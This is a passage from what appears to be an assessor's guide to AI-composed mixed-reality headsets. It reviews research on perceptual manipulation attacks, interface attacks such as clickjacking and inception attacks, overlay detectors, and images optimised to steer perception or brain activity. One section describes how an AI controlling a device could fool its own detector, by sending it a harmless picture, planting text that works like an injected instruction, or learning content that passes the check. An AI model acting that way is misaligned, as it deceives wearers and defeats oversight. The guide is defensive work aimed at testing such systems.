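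The view of the room should return when tracking fails. The assessor can test this by darkening the room or covering the cameras. Some headsets use the same cameras to track movement and film the surroundings. The Steam Frame, for instance, has four tracking cameras, two of which can also show the room in black and white, according to UploadVR's *Valve Officially Announces Steam Frame, A "Streaming-First" Standalone VR Headset*. If the room is too dark or those cameras are covered, the headset can't show the room, so it should at least stop the scene and tell the wearer to stand still.

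Inaccurate tracking is harder to detect than tracking that fails completely. To look for errors, the assessor can tape a line of known length to the floor, have someone walk along it and compare its length with the distance the headset records. The test is worth repeating after an interruption, because Jiang and colleagues found that a position error could persist after the disturbance ended.

The size of the room limits how much a warning can do. Suppose a wearer walks at 1.35 metres a second, a normal walking speed, and takes one second to notice the warning and stop. That uses up 1.35 metres. If the headset also misjudges its position by 0.6 metres, as in the walking test, the warning has to appear almost two metres before the wall:

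1.35 + 0.6 = 1.95 metres

A room 3.4 metres wide, like the one in the human joystick experiment, would have no floor left to walk on. Few homes have much more free space than that, so an assessor should not approve an AI-composed scene that makes people walk at full speed for use in most homes. Scenes for people who stand in one place need less room. Sitting removes most of the danger from walls, but an unsteady picture can still make the wearer sick, and a wearer who stands up dizzy can fall.

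## Checking whether virtual content can mislead the wearer

A wearer sitting safely in a chair can still take the wrong medicine if the headset shows a false label on the bottle. An assessor therefore needs to check whether virtual content can misrepresent the real world. The assessor also needs to check whether one program can cover another's buttons or imitate the headset's own menus, so that wearers don't know which program they are using.

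Rosenberg distinguishes content that annotates a person's view from content that becomes part of their mental model of the room. A caption floating beside a door is an annotation, while a realistic "Closed" sign on the door may pass for part of the building. He considers the second kind far more powerful because people can easily mistake it for reality. Experiments partly support him, but people also changed their behaviour because of objects they knew were virtual.

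### Three attacks on perception

A perceptual manipulation attack uses virtual content to distort how a wearer perceives the world and so change what they do. Cheng, Tian and colleagues tested three such attacks on 21 people in *Exploring User Reactions and Mental Models Towards Perceptual Manipulation Attacks* (2023). Participants sat at a real monitor, wearing a headset that showed them the room through a camera. They believed the study was about how well people do tasks in a headset.

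In the first task, participants had to click a mouse as soon as a box on the monitor turned from red to green. They did this first without any virtual content, and then while the headset sometimes drew a virtual box. When a green virtual box appeared while the real one was still red, 15 of the 21 participants clicked too early. Nobody had made that mistake in 168 trials without virtual content. Five of the other six clicked late when the real box turned green. The researchers had made the virtual box partly transparent and slightly misaligned so that participants could see the real one the whole time.

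Virtual boxes disrupted people's responses even when their colour matched that of the real boxes. When both turned green together, 14 people were unusually slow, and when both were red, six clicked by mistake. Surprise or distraction therefore probably explains some of the effect. The effect also continued after the virtual boxes had gone. When no virtual box was present, 33 of 84 clicks in the attack round were late, compared with 10 of 168 in the earlier round.

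The second attack used sound. Participants had to repeat sequences of flashing buttons from memory, and the sequences got longer at each level. When the headset played phone sounds during the fourth level, 12 people failed it, compared with two in the round without sounds. Similar sounds at the easier second level had much less effect. Seven of the 20 people whose interviews the researchers could analyse at first thought the sounds were real.

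For the third attack, participants counted the red cards in a series of virtual cards while an instruction to raise their hand appeared on the monitor behind the cards. The instruction became more and more conspicuous, but 13 of the 21 participants raised their hand only after the cards had gone. Ten of those 13 were among the 16 people whom the researchers had told to stay aware of their surroundings. People absorbed in a task also miss obvious things without a headset, as psychologists showed in a 1999 experiment with a person in a gorilla suit. The result doesn't show that virtual cards are more absorbing than a phone, but a headset app can put the distraction directly in front of whatever the wearer needs to see.

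Some participants developed defences, but these did not always help. One noticed that a virtual green box appeared at the same time as the real one, so he decided to click whenever he saw a virtual box. The next virtual box was red, and he clicked on it. Eight people tried to ignore the virtual content and focus on what was behind it, which took extra effort. Most participants first thought the attacks were glitches, and some thought the boxes were there to help them. The attacks also affected the two participants who worked out the full purpose of the study.

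Most participants were young and had technical backgrounds. The coloured boxes appeared in the same order for everyone, and the card task always came last. The percentages are therefore a poor estimate of how often a driver would brake for a false signal, but they do show that a virtual object can cause a mistake without good graphics or exact placement.

### False objects in everyday tasks

In *Is It Real?*, Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026) tested tasks closer to what people might do with a headset. Twenty-six people wore an Apple Vision Pro and used four assistance apps, each of which also showed something misleading.

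| Task | Misleading content | What participants did |
|---|---|---|
| Building with blocks | Copies of real blocks that opened an advertisement when touched | 22 mistook a copy for a real block at least once |
| Tidying a desk | Flowers on a waste bin, which made it look like a flowerpot | 22 gave up on the step that needed the bin |
| Choosing between identical products | Attractive designs on the dearer item and unpleasant ones on the cheaper | The designs influenced 22 or 23, depending on the product |
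| Walking to the next table | A wet-floor sign, a folding table and a stack of boxes in the path | 23 walked around at least one |

Only three people thought the obstacles were real. The other 20 knew they were virtual and walked around them anyway, some because a virtual box might hide something real. That is a sensible precaution in a headset, so a label saying "virtual" would probably not have stopped the detours. An app could steer someone's steps without completely deceiving them.

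In the desk task, eleven people could tell that the flowers on the bin were virtual, but they assumed that the whole flowerpot was virtual too and never considered that a real object might be underneath. An obvious fake can therefore hide a real object, such as a fire extinguisher. Participants found touch more reliable than sight for telling real objects from virtual ones, but people don't touch every object in a room.

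The shopping result is weaker than the table suggests. The purchases were imaginary, and the products in each pair were identical, so participants had little besides the price and the virtual design to base a choice on. The researchers also counted people as influenced if their choice or reasoning depended on the design, even if they picked the cheaper item. Nineteen of the 26 were influenced towards the more expensive T-shirt, which had a virtual Nike logo. None of the tasks included a comparison round without misleading content. This matters less for the bin task, because people can normally find a bin on the desk in front of them.

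When participants noticed something odd, none of them first suspected an attack. They thought they were evaluating apps, which may have encouraged them to blame bugs. They gave the shopping and walking apps usability scores of about 80 out of 100, compared with about 70 for the two apps whose tricks disrupted the task more. Good user reviews are therefore little evidence that an overlay isn't misleading people.

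For *Demonstrating Visual Information Manipulation Attacks in Augmented Reality*, Xiu and Gorlatova (2025) built a toy city at Duke University on a corkboard 90 centimetres long. People drove a remote-controlled car through it while wearing a Meta Quest 3. The headset changed the hospital's label to "hotel" and the hotel's to "clinic", and added false road signs and roadblocks. In a pilot test, the researchers asked three people to drive to the hotel. Two went to the hospital without realising that its label was false.

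heise's *Researchers warn of visual attacks in Augmented Reality* presents this as evidence of how easily people can be deceived. Three people are far too few to estimate that, and a real hospital has ambulances outside and other clues that a toy one lacks. The test does show that a consumer headset can replace the words on a sign well enough to send somebody to the wrong building. Xiu and Gorlatova plan a full user study.

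### Why warnings and bad reviews may not be enough

Warning people seems an obvious remedy if they don't suspect manipulation. In the 2025 study *Just stop doing everything for now!*, Sajid, Bukhari and colleagues told 20 participants to expect it. The participants worked in pairs from separate rooms, wearing HoloLens 2 headsets, and assembled a picture of a rocket from virtual shapes that both partners could move. In one round, trying to move one shape moved a different one. In another, an invisible box stopped participants from selecting some shapes at a distance.

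The researchers had asked participants to look for attacks, but more than half reported none in the round with the invisible box, and about 30% reported none when the wrong shape moved. In the round without an attack, about 30% reported one because the headset had misread their pinching gestures. Even users who had been warned often missed attacks, and some mistook ordinary faults for attacks.

The task took 5.25 minutes on average without an attack, 6.54 with the invisible box and 8.54 when the wrong shapes moved. Only the last increase was statistically significant. With 20 participants, the study could easily have missed a smaller effect.

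The attacks also made partners distrust each other. One participant looked back at a half-finished rocket, saw that it had changed, and told their partner, who had not touched it, to "just stop doing everything for now". Another said that someone working alone knows an unexpected change is a problem, but with a partner there are "two suspects". The effects on larger groups are mostly unknown. *CAESAR* (2026), which presents a mixed-reality search-and-rescue game for testing such attacks, describes their effect on coordination and group decisions as underexplored.

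Companies might also avoid misleading content because customers dislike it. In *Mind Games! Exploring the Impact of Dark Patterns in Mixed Reality Scenarios*, Meinhardt, Demharter and colleagues (2025) studied "dark patterns", designs that steer people towards choices they might not otherwise make. They showed 74 people 13 videos of a city walk as seen through mixed-reality glasses. Twelve of the videos each applied one of four dark patterns to a place, a product or a person, and the thirteenth had none.

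All the dark patterns made viewers less comfortable and less willing to use such glasses. They also increased reactance, the urge to resist perceived limits on one's freedom. Meinhardt and colleagues found that viewers reacted worst to designs that interfered with people, such as by obscuring somebody's face, and to designs that cost money, such as by adding products to a shopping cart unasked.

These viewers watched videos and made no decisions, so the study measures how people feel about such designs but not how well they work. Users' dislike may discourage a company from covering people's faces, but it is less likely to discourage the kind of manipulation in the shopping task, which people found pleasant to use.

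### When one program covers or imitates another

Software from several companies can draw in the same scene. For example, an app may include another company's advertising library, and neither company has much reason to trust the other. *When the User Is Inside the User Interface* (Cheng, Bhattacharya and colleagues, 2024) examined five augmented reality platforms: Google's ARCore, Apple's ARKit, Microsoft's HoloLens, Meta's Oculus and WebXR, a standard for browsers. A web browser can confine an advertisement to its own frame, but augmented reality had no equivalent at the time.

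The researchers tested how each platform handled three things:

- **Objects in the same place.** If two virtual objects overlap exactly, the one that the user sees should also be the one that responds to a touch.
- **Invisible objects.** An object that nobody can see may still be able to receive a touch.
- **Artificial input.** A program can simulate a touch, and the object that receives it may be unable to tell it from the user's own.

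On ARKit, users saw the second of two overlapping cubes, but their touch went to the first. All five platforms allowed invisible objects to receive input, and none let an object distinguish a person's input from a program's. The table shows the attacks that these weaknesses allow.

| Attack | Effect on the user | Platforms that allow it |
|---|---|---|
| Blocking | Can't select an object that is in plain view | All five |
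| Forged input | A program activates a button in the user's name | All five |
| Interception | A hidden program records a PIN and passes it on, so that nothing seems wrong | All five |
| Clickjacking | Touching one object activates another | Three, one of them unreliably |
| Erasure | Another program's content disappears | WebXR |

Every platform therefore allowed at least three of the five attacks. The team demonstrated each attack on one platform and inferred from the tests which others were vulnerable, so some entries in the table are predictions. The tests on Apple's and Google's platforms used phones and predate the Vision Pro.

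Cheng and colleagues reported their findings to the companies but describe no fixes. Banning the features isn't practical because they have legitimate uses. For instance, invisible objects let surgeons in training look through an overlay. The researchers suggest attaching a record of origin to every input, as web browsers already do. An assessor can check whether a current platform does this, and place two buttons in the same spot to see whether the visible one responds.

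In a "man-in-the-room" attack, an intruder invisibly joins other people's virtual room. The group that ran the human joystick experiment used this attack to eavesdrop on users of Bigscreen. Bigscreen's makers then fixed the flaws, which was comparatively easy because the attack depended on errors in one company's software.

Imitating the whole system is harder to rule out. *Inception Attacks* (2024), from the University of Chicago, describes an attack that traps a VR user inside a malicious app that looks like the complete system. Users believe they are in their normal home environment, opening apps and talking to friends, but everything passes through the malicious app. The attacker can record what they type and change what they see or hear, including what other people appear to do. An attacker could get the app onto the headset through any of several security flaws, so fixing one would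 not end the danger.

In SwitchAR, a 2025 mixed-reality experiment with 20 people, Wang and colleagues secretly replaced the live camera view with a three-dimensional reconstruction of the room. No participant noticed the switch unprompted. A reconstruction can't show a person who has just walked in, so it could be dangerous even if it was accurate when the system made it.

### If the AI is supposed to be there

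Nearly all of these researchers assumed the attacker was an intruder. An AI that composes the overlay as part of its job already has authorized access, so an assessor has to work out which results depended on breaking in.

The results about perception did not depend on who drew the content, since a false green box causes the same mistake whoever draws it. Wang and colleagues assumed that somebody had tampered with the app, but the tampered app used only the normal permissions to sense the room and draw in it. An AI shopping assistant would need the same permissions to put a price above a shelf, so it could draw something misleading without any break-in. But the researchers positioned the copied blocks by hand, and how well an AI would do this by itself is untested.

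A well-behaved AI can mistakenly cause the same harm as an attacker. If it misreads an exit number and displays the wrong one over the sign, the driver takes the wrong exit. People may also trust an authorised assistant more. Some participants in the coloured-box experiment assumed that the unexplained boxes were there to help, and with a real assistant that assumption would usually be correct.

An authorised app can even replace the headset's view of the room. *ShadAR* (2026) describes a harmless app that changes how the surroundings look when the wearer asks. The Quest 3 doesn't let apps edit its own view of the room, so ShadAR switches that view off and shows video from one of the headset's cameras instead. With only one camera, the picture lacks depth, which a wearer might well notice. But an assessor can't assume that an app can only place things on top of the headset's own view.

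The interface attacks carry over less well, because most of them are ways for one program to interfere with another. An AI that designs the whole page doesn't need clickjacking, because it can write "Cancel" on a button that confirms the order. It also doesn't need to intercept a PIN that the wearer types into a form it made. Forged input is the exception, because a company may require the wearer to approve each payment, and that doesn't protect the wearer if the AI can simulate the touch and the payment software can't tell it from a real one.

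Whether the Inception attack requires an intruder depends on how much of the display the AI controls. An AI that runs the headset's whole interface already stands between the wearer and everything else, so it doesn't need to imitate the system. An AI confined to one app would have to overstep its role to imitate the system, for example by drawing a copy of the settings menu. The man-in-the-room attack also requires an intruder, but an AI that hosts a virtual room could listen to everyone in it without showing itself.

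### Detectors for misleading overlays

Rules about where virtual content may appear can keep an arrow from covering a stop sign, but not from pointing the wrong way. Several detectors therefore use vision-language models, AI models that can answer questions about pictures. One of them, *ViDDAR* (Xiu, Scargill and Gorlatova, 2025), compares the camera's picture of the room with the same picture after the headset or phone has added virtual content.

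ViDDAR handles covered objects and changed meanings separately. To find covered objects, the model names the most important object in the camera picture, such as a warning sign. Other software outlines the object and measures how much of it the virtual content hides. If a quarter or more is hidden, the device makes the virtual content more transparent. On 306 pairs of images, this method was correct 92.15% of the time. Supplying the name of the important object raised the figure only to 93.14%, so most of the remaining errors probably came from the outlining and measuring. The quarter rule could also miss a small overlay that hides the word "no" on a sign.

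Changes in meaning are harder to detect. The model uses both pictures to judge whether the virtual content would give people a false idea of a real object, as when a virtual plant makes a loudspeaker look like a flowerpot. It was right in 82.46% of 114 cases. The published figures imply that it caught 37 of 44 misleading overlays and wrongly flagged 13 of 70 harmless ones.

That false-alarm rate would be a serious problem in daily use. Suppose that one overlay in 1,000 is misleading and the detector checks all 1,000. It would probably catch the misleading one, but it would also raise false alarms over about 186 of the others:

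999 × 13/70 ≈ 186

Wearers would soon learn to ignore the warnings. Accuracy also depends heavily on the choice of model. It fell to 42.98% with a smaller model, LLaVA-Next-8b, because that model called most of the scenes misleading.

*Detecting Visual Information Manipulation Attacks in Augmented Reality* (Xiu and Gorlatova, 2025) describes VIM-Sense, a second detector from Duke, which focuses on signs and symbols. It combines a vision-language model with software that reads text. Examples of the attacks include an exit number changed from 3 to 8 and a virtual arrow that points away from an emergency room. VIM-Sense was right 88.94% of the time on 452 pairs of videos from 202 scenes.

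Both systems are slow. ViDDAR took an average of 9.62 seconds to judge whether virtual content had changed a scene's meaning over the better of two network connections, and 12.30 seconds over the other. VIM-Sense took about seven seconds. At a normal walking speed, somebody following a false arrow would cover about 13 metres before ViDDAR's warning arrived. ViDDAR took only 533 milliseconds to detect that virtual content was covering an important object, but that excludes the time the model needs to name the object, which adds several seconds in a new place.

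Xiu and colleagues argue that the delay is tolerable for changed meanings because these tend to last a while, so an occasional check is enough. This is plausible for a plant on a loudspeaker but much less so for a traffic signal. In the version they tested, the user also had to request each check, and people who suspect nothing have no reason to do so. Their best results came from GPT-4o, a model from 2024. Newer models are probably more accurate and may be faster, so an assessor should retest a detector with the model the product will use.

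ViDDAR counts an overlay as misleading only if it fits the real object closely, looks realistic and gives a false impression, so a badly aligned virtual exit sign above a door counts as harmless. But the green boxes that caused 15 people to click too early were misaligned and partly transparent, and 20 people walked around obstacles they knew were virtual. Even a detector with 100% accuracy by this definition could let through content that changes what people do.

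Sound is another gap, since both detectors examine only pictures. *Toward Safe, Trustworthy and Realistic Augmented Reality User Experience* (Xiu, 2025) lists attacks on several senses at once as future work, along with models that run efficiently on the device.

### Can the AI fool its own detector?

ViDDAR gets both its pictures from the AR device it is meant to check. If an attacker or an AI controls that device, it can send the detector a harmless version of the scene while the wearer sees something else. A better model would not help, because the detector would still be analyzing the wrong picture. The researchers did not test ViDDAR against anyone trying to deceive it.

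This risk depends on what the AI controls. If the AI only supplies content to an app, the operating system can send the detector both the raw picture from the camera and the finished picture from the display without involving the app, so the AI can't swap them. If the AI can change the system software, it can still swap the pictures, and a detector that depends on that software adds little protection.

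The detector can be fooled even when the pictures it receives are genuine. A vision-language model reads the words in a scene, so an overlay could include text that the detector mistakes for instructions, much as planted text can take over an AI assistant. If the same model composes the scene and checks it, it may also repeat its own mistakes, such as misreading the notice on a lift door. Using a different model for the check would help, though two models can make the same mistakes. Developers should also avoid rewarding the composing AI for passing the check, since it could learn to produce misleading content that the detector accepts.

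An assessor can learn more by trying to defeat the detector than by asking for its accuracy. This means showing the wearer false signs that are not in any public test set, and measuring how many the detector finds and how long it takes. The test should also include many harmless overlays so that the assessor can count false alarms.

A simpler protection is a control that hides all virtual content at once, which heise calls a "reality button". Cheng and colleagues propose something similar and compare it to pressing Ctrl-Alt-Delete on a PC. Nobody has to decide which overlays are misleading, but wearers have to remember to use the control, so it would work best as a habit before they take medicine or cross a road. Wang and colleagues suggest that the operating system, rather than the app, should interrupt people before consequential actions.

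To test such a control, the assessor can put a false sign in view, press the button and see whether the sign disappears. The button should also work while the app is frozen. An app like ShadAR draws the room itself, so the headset has to bring back its own camera view as well as remove the overlays.

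## Judging images designed to influence perception or brain activity

A button that hides virtual content can remove a false sign, but it helps less if an AI has altered the picture itself too subtly for the wearer to notice. An optimised image is one computed to produce a chosen response in a viewer's perception or brain activity. Researchers generally make one by adjusting a picture until a computer model predicts the response they want. The picture can be still, so a filter for flashing would not catch it. In laboratory tests, optimised images have biased people's answers and changed activity in chosen parts of the brain. There is much less evidence about whether they could change what a headset wearer believes or does.

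### Altered pictures and forced choices

Someone can change a photo of a bear so slightly that people still see a bear, but an image-recognition program classifies it as a truck. Computer scientists call such pictures adversarial images, and for years they generally assumed that the changes had no effect on people.

*Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues, 2018) tested that assumption on 38 people. Each picture stayed on the screen for 63 or 71 milliseconds, followed by a burst of random patterns to cut short the brain's processing of it. Participants then pressed one of two buttons to say what they had seen. In one test, both answers were wrong. For example, participants had to answer "cat" or "dog" for a picture of an aeroplane, altered so that programs tended to classify it as a dog. Participants were more likely than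 chance would explain to give the answer that the changes favoured.

In another test, the right answer was one of the choices, and the altered pictures still caused more mistakes than the originals. Turning the same changes upside down led to fewer mistakes than leaving them upright, so a general loss of picture quality doesn't explain the result. But the changes were large enough to see, and Elsayed and colleagues did not expect them to mislead anyone with unlimited time. Pedestrians may also glance at a sign for only a fraction of a second, but they don't see a burst of random patterns right afterward, as participants in the experiment did.

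In *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, Zhou and Firestone (2019) showed 200 people abstract patterns that a program had mistaken for familiar objects, and asked which of two labels the program had chosen. People picked the right label 74% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Common sense could explain some of this result, since an orange-yellow blob looks more like a bagel than a pinwheel. But most people still tended to agree with the program's first choice when the alternative was its second choice, such as "pretzel" instead of "bagel".

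In a reply, *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, Dujmović and colleagues found that the agreement was weak and varied widely between people and images. It fell to near chance when they controlled for details such as which answers participants could choose from. Whichever side is right, the participants could see the patterns plainly and were trying to guess a label, so their success is not evidence that images can influence people without their noticing.

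Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023), in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, came closer to testing that. In three experiments, each with about 390 people, they showed two almost identical versions of a photo side by side, with no time limit. For example, they altered one version of an omelette photo towards "cat" and the other towards "truck", then asked participants which looked more like a cat. The smallest changes shifted no part of the picture by more than 1% of its brightness range. With these, people chose the version altered towards "cat" 52% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. A neural network's outputs matched the changes 85.3% of the time.

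The effect is small but seems real. It grew as the changes got larger, and people's answers about the same pair shifted when they were asked which version looked more like a truck, so they weren't simply choosing the sharper picture. Elsayed and Mozer (2024) report in *Images altered to trick machine vision can influence humans too* that participants typically felt their choices were arbitrary. The changes therefore influenced people without their awareness, but participants still saw an omelette and made few mistakes when asked directly what a picture showed.

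In 1,000 such choices, about 520 would go the way the changes pointed, 20 more than an even split. Veerabadran and colleagues warn that even a weak effect could be reliable across a large population, because an AI can produce the changes automatically. This would matter most when people have no preference and must pick something, unlike a shopper who wants the cheaper kettle or can leave without buying one. The researchers did not test whether such changes can make a face look more trustworthy, which they name as an open question.

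*Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts* (Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo, 2023) found a much stronger effect. (ANNs are artificial neural networks.) Online participants saw a picture for a fifth of a second and assigned it to one of nine animal categories. When the researchers had altered the picture towards a particular category, people chose that category about 60% of the time, compared with 11% for guessing. When the researchers started from arbitrary pictures from the internet and social media, people chose the intended category 55% of the time. The researchers designed these changes with computer models that are closer to human vision than standard image-recognition models. Changes designed with a standard model did not steer people's answers.

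These changes were also roughly ten times the size, averaged over the whole picture, of the smallest ones in Veerabadran and colleagues' experiments. If a photo of a dog has acquired some of the features of a crab, "crab" may be a fair answer. Participants were asked to name an animal, so we can't tell from their answers whether they would have noticed the tampering.

Researchers who say that a change is invisible need to test that separately. In *SCOOTER* (2025), a benchmark with more than 30,000 ratings, people easily distinguished authentic images from ones altered by supposedly imperceptible methods. Those methods restrict changes less than Veerabadran and colleagues did, so people might still miss the smallest changes.

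### Changes in brain responses

In *Noninvasive precision modulation of high-level neural population activity via natural vision perturbations*, Gaziv, Goulding and colleagues (2025) measured how optimised images affect the brain. They ran six experiments on three macaque monkeys with electrodes implanted in the inferior temporal cortex, an area that helps to recognise objects. They recorded from about ten sites at a time and used the images to try to raise activity in a chosen pattern, with as little other change as possible.

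The typical shift in the intended direction was 2.7 standard deviations of a site's normal responses to a set of natural photos. Four standard deviations cover roughly the whole normal range, so the shift was about two thirds of that range. It was about 2.6 times as large as the unintended shifts.

The computer model had predicted larger and more precise shifts. More data might not close the gap, because even in a simulation with far more data than anyone could collect from a monkey, the precision was only about a fifth of what the model predicted.

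It also helped that the monkeys kept their gaze near a dot and that the researchers had recorded each animal's responses to more than 10,000 photos the day before. Each picture needed its own alteration, because the model yielded no single change that would work on all of them. An AI that draws a scene has the picture before the wearer sees it, which would help, but it would not normally have electrodes in the wearer's brain. The shifts were about as large when the researchers imitated natural viewing by showing a series of close-ups from a larger scene. They left tests of behaviour to future work and call human uses, perhaps through augmented reality glasses, "prospective and speculative".

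Studies of people often use functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks blood flow as an indirect sign of brain activity. In *Visualizing and Controlling Cortical Responses Using Voxel-Weighted Activation Maximization* (a voxel is a small block of tissue in a scan), Shinkle and Lescroart (2025) designed images to activate each of five visual areas and scanned two people while they viewed the images. In each person, four of the five areas responded more to the images designed for them than to those designed for other areas. The difference was statistically significant in three areas for one person and one area for the other. The researchers then designed images using data from four people and showed the images to four others. Three areas responded significantly more to the images designed for them.

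The images for a face-selective area contained recognisable parts of faces. Ordinary photos of faces also excite that area. The researchers compared designed images only with each other, so the study doesn't show that a designed image works better than a good photo. They also didn't measure behaviour.

*NeuroVolve* (Chen, Jamison and colleagues, 2025) compared designed images with ordinary ones. The study targeted the amygdala, a structure deep in the brain that is involved in emotion. Six participants, whose scans had played no part in designing the images, each viewed 325 pictures twice. Some were ordinary photos for which a model had predicted a high, low or near-zero response. The researchers had generated the others to raise or lower the response.

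The generated images meant to raise the response did raise it compared with the near-zero photos, but not significantly more than the top-ranked ordinary photos did (p = 0.870; researchers usually call a difference significant only if p is below 0.05). The generated images meant to lower the response did not significantly reduce it (p = 0.088), while the low-ranked ordinary photos did.

Unsurprisingly, the images that raised the amygdala's response mostly showed faces with strong expressions, such as open-mouthed smiles, and those meant to lower it showed buildings and vehicles. The model used to design the images averaged data from eight other people, and Chen and colleagues suggest that images designed for one individual might work better. They measured the amygdala's response in this experiment, but not mood or choice.

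### MindPilot's simulations and human tests

*MindPilot* (Li, Xie and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that shows pictures, measures the reaction and uses it to choose or generate the next ones. This is close to Rosenberg's feedback loop, except that the system can measure the reaction by electroencephalography (EEG), which picks up the brain's electrical signals through electrodes on the scalp. Much of the published evidence comes from simulations rather than the tests on people.

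In the simulations, a program took the place of the person and predicted the EEG that each picture would evoke. The system searched for pictures whose predicted EEG resembled a target. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, the average similarity rose from 0.60 for random pictures to 0.85 for the best ones. But the program's predictions had an average correlation of only about 0.33 with real EEG, partly because EEG is noisy. A picture that works on the program may therefore not work on a person.

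Ten people took part in the human tests. In the first task, they memorised a target picture for a minute, then looked at other pictures for five seconds each while their EEG guided the selection. They rated how similar each picture was to the target, and the ratings rose over ten rounds. The system's EEG-based similarity scores correlated with these ratings, but that analysis covers only six people. The researchers excluded the other four for poor recordings and gave no numerical threshold. The task is also closer to detecting what people have in mind than to changing it.

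In the second task, people looked at each picture for two seconds and rated how it made them feel, from 0 for sad to 1 for happy. The average rating rose from 0.45 to 0.60 over ten rounds. The system used only these ratings, not EEG, so the result is not evidence that it can control mood through brain signals. It could use the ratings to show participants more pictures like the ones they had found pleasant. The main text reports no comparison group that saw randomly chosen pictures, so some of the rise might have happened anyway. A rating given just after seeing a picture is also weak evidence of how somebody feels ten minutes later.

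The second task should still concern an assessor because it needed little equipment, and any app with a rating button can collect the same signal.

### Why a brain response is not a belief or an action

Several steps separate a picture from an action. The picture changes activity in part of the brain, and the person sees or feels something, forms a belief or wish, and may then act on it. The picture's influence can fade at any of these steps.

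In the macaque experiments, the altered pictures looked almost the same as the originals to the researchers, yet some pushed neural activity beyond its normal range. Gaziv and colleagues suggest that many patterns of activity in this area may correspond to much the same perception. If so, an image could cause a large change in the recordings without noticeably changing what the animal sees. The recordings also covered only about ten sites in an area with roughly 10 million neurons.

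A response in one brain area doesn't identify a feeling either. The amygdala is well known for its role in fear, but in *NeuroVolve* it responded strongly to pictures that included many smiling faces, so the scan alone could not show whether a viewer was frightened or pleased.

Feelings also depend on what people think they are looking at. *What We Talk About When We Talk About Emotion Editing* (Zhan, Gu and Fang, 2026) takes an example from a 2002 study, in which a photo of women crying outside a church could show a funeral or a wedding. People in that study felt less bad about the same photos when they reinterpreted them.

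Brain responses can still affect behaviour. According to *Model-Guided Microstimulation Steers Primate Visual Behavior* (2025), electrical stimulation of the inferior temporal cortex biased monkeys' choices, though the researchers had not completed their baseline tests. Veerabadran and colleagues describe a 2020 study in which researchers used a model of face-selective neurons in macaques to alter pictures. Both monkeys and people classified the pictures as predicted, but the alterations were easy to see. None of these studies shows that a change too subtle to notice can affect a decision that matters to someone.

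### A stronger channel or a small laboratory effect?

Some of the results could be early signs of a stronger channel of influence. In 2018 Elsayed and colleagues relied on showing images for less than a tenth of a second, but by 2023 the same researchers and several new colleagues had found a bias even when people could look for as long as they liked. Models closer to human vision also produced much larger effects than standard ones, so better models might increase the effects further.

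An AI may not need to scan its target's brain to predict its responses. *A foundation model of vision, audition, and language for in-silico neuroscience* (d'Ascoli, Rapin and colleagues, 2026) describes TRIBE v2, a Meta model built using more than 1,000 hours of fMRI recordings from 720 people. The model predicts brain responses to video, sound and language, even for people whose scans it has never received. Through a headset, an AI could also repeat a weak influence thousands of times and track where the wearer was looking.

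Zhan and colleagues used TRIBE v2 to help edit the emotion of a picture. Their results matched the requested emotion 91.75% of the time, compared with 70.5% for the editor they started from. But a software classifier judged the emotions, so these figures don't measure how viewers felt. The researchers also chose the 400 test requests after the fact.

TRIBE v2's original evaluation also left out tests that matter for a headset. It did not cover how early visual areas map positions in the visual field, or how one area responds to motion, according to *An In-Silico Audit of Topographic Organization in a Multimodal Brain-Response Model* (2026).

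The other interpretation is that these are small laboratory effects that ordinary pictures can match. *NeuroVolve* directly supports this, as does *Regressor-Guided Image Editing Shifts Emotion and Disengagement Timing in Social Media* (Gebhardt, Willardt and colleagues, 2025), which aimed to help people spend less time online by making pictures less emotionally intense. When 56 people rated individual pictures, the best editing method made the pictures more emotionally neutral without making them look significantly worse.

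The researchers then assigned people to a social media feed with original, edited or greyscale pictures, and analysed data from 182 of them. Participants could move to a second feed at any time after 30 seconds. Compared with the originals, the edited pictures did not change the average time people spent in the first feed or the feelings they reported about it. In an exploratory analysis of the 171 people who left before time ran out, those with edited pictures left sooner, but so did those with greyscale ones. Many phones already have a greyscale setting, so this is little evidence of a new kind of influence.

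The study could have missed a small effect, because it had only about 60 people in each group and they rated their feelings once. Its edits also changed what the pictures showed, for example by adding clothing or making people look older. Editing took more than a minute per picture, which is too slow for a live view, though an app could prepare pictures in advance.

The second reading currently has better support. In the two studies that compared designed images with a simple alternative, the designed images had no clear advantage in the amygdala's response or in browsing time. The largest shifts in people's answers came from changes big enough to alter what a picture shows. But comparisons with a simple alternative are rare, and participants in these studies viewed pictures on ordinary screens or in a scanner. An assessor should treat unnoticed control through images as unproven but not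 rule it out.

The second reading is also somewhat worrying. If a well-chosen photo of a smiling face works as well as a designed image, an AI can use the photo to get the same response, and an inspector will find no trace of tampering.

### An experiment that would decide

The deciding experiment would test whether designed images change a real choice more than the best ordinary images do, when people view them normally and don't notice the design. Volunteers could wear a headset and spend a small sum on one of two equally priced snacks. They would consent beforehand to seeing pictures that might have been altered, and learn the details afterwards. The researchers would publish their analysis plan in advance and randomly assign volunteers to four groups.

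| Pictures the group sees | Purpose |
|---|---|
| Unaltered photos of the snacks | Shows what people choose without any influence |
| Photos with equally large but random changes | Shows whether any alteration has an effect |
| Ordinary photos that present one snack as attractively as possible | Shows what a good advertiser could achieve |
| Images designed to favour that snack | Tests the designed images themselves |

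A separate test would check whether people can pick out the designed images. If they can't, and those images change more choices than the advertiser's photos do, the case for a new channel of influence would be strong. If both sets of images change about as many choices in a large enough study, the risk is much like that of ordinary advertising. Brain recordings might help explain the result, but people's choices are the outcome that matters.

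The study would have to be large. Suppose each person makes one choice, and the researchers want an 80% chance of detecting a shift from 50% to 52% at the usual 5% significance level. The number of people needed in each group is about:

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.50 × 0.50 + 0.52 × 0.48) ÷ 0.02² ≈ 9,800

Having each person make several choices would reduce that number, and a larger effect would reduce it much more. An effect too small to detect with thousands of people would probably matter little to any one wearer.

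Until somebody runs such an experiment, an assessor can look for the components an AI would need. One is a program that scores pictures by the emotion or brain response they are likely to produce. Another is a connection that lets ratings, viewing time or brain signals affect which picture comes next. The company should explain what each is for, whether or not the result would legally count as "subliminal".

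The assessor can also ask the company to keep the original of any photo that its AI alters. Software can compare the two versions and find changes that no person would notice. A picture that the AI generated from scratch has no original to compare it with.

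## Judging persuasion that adapts to the wearer

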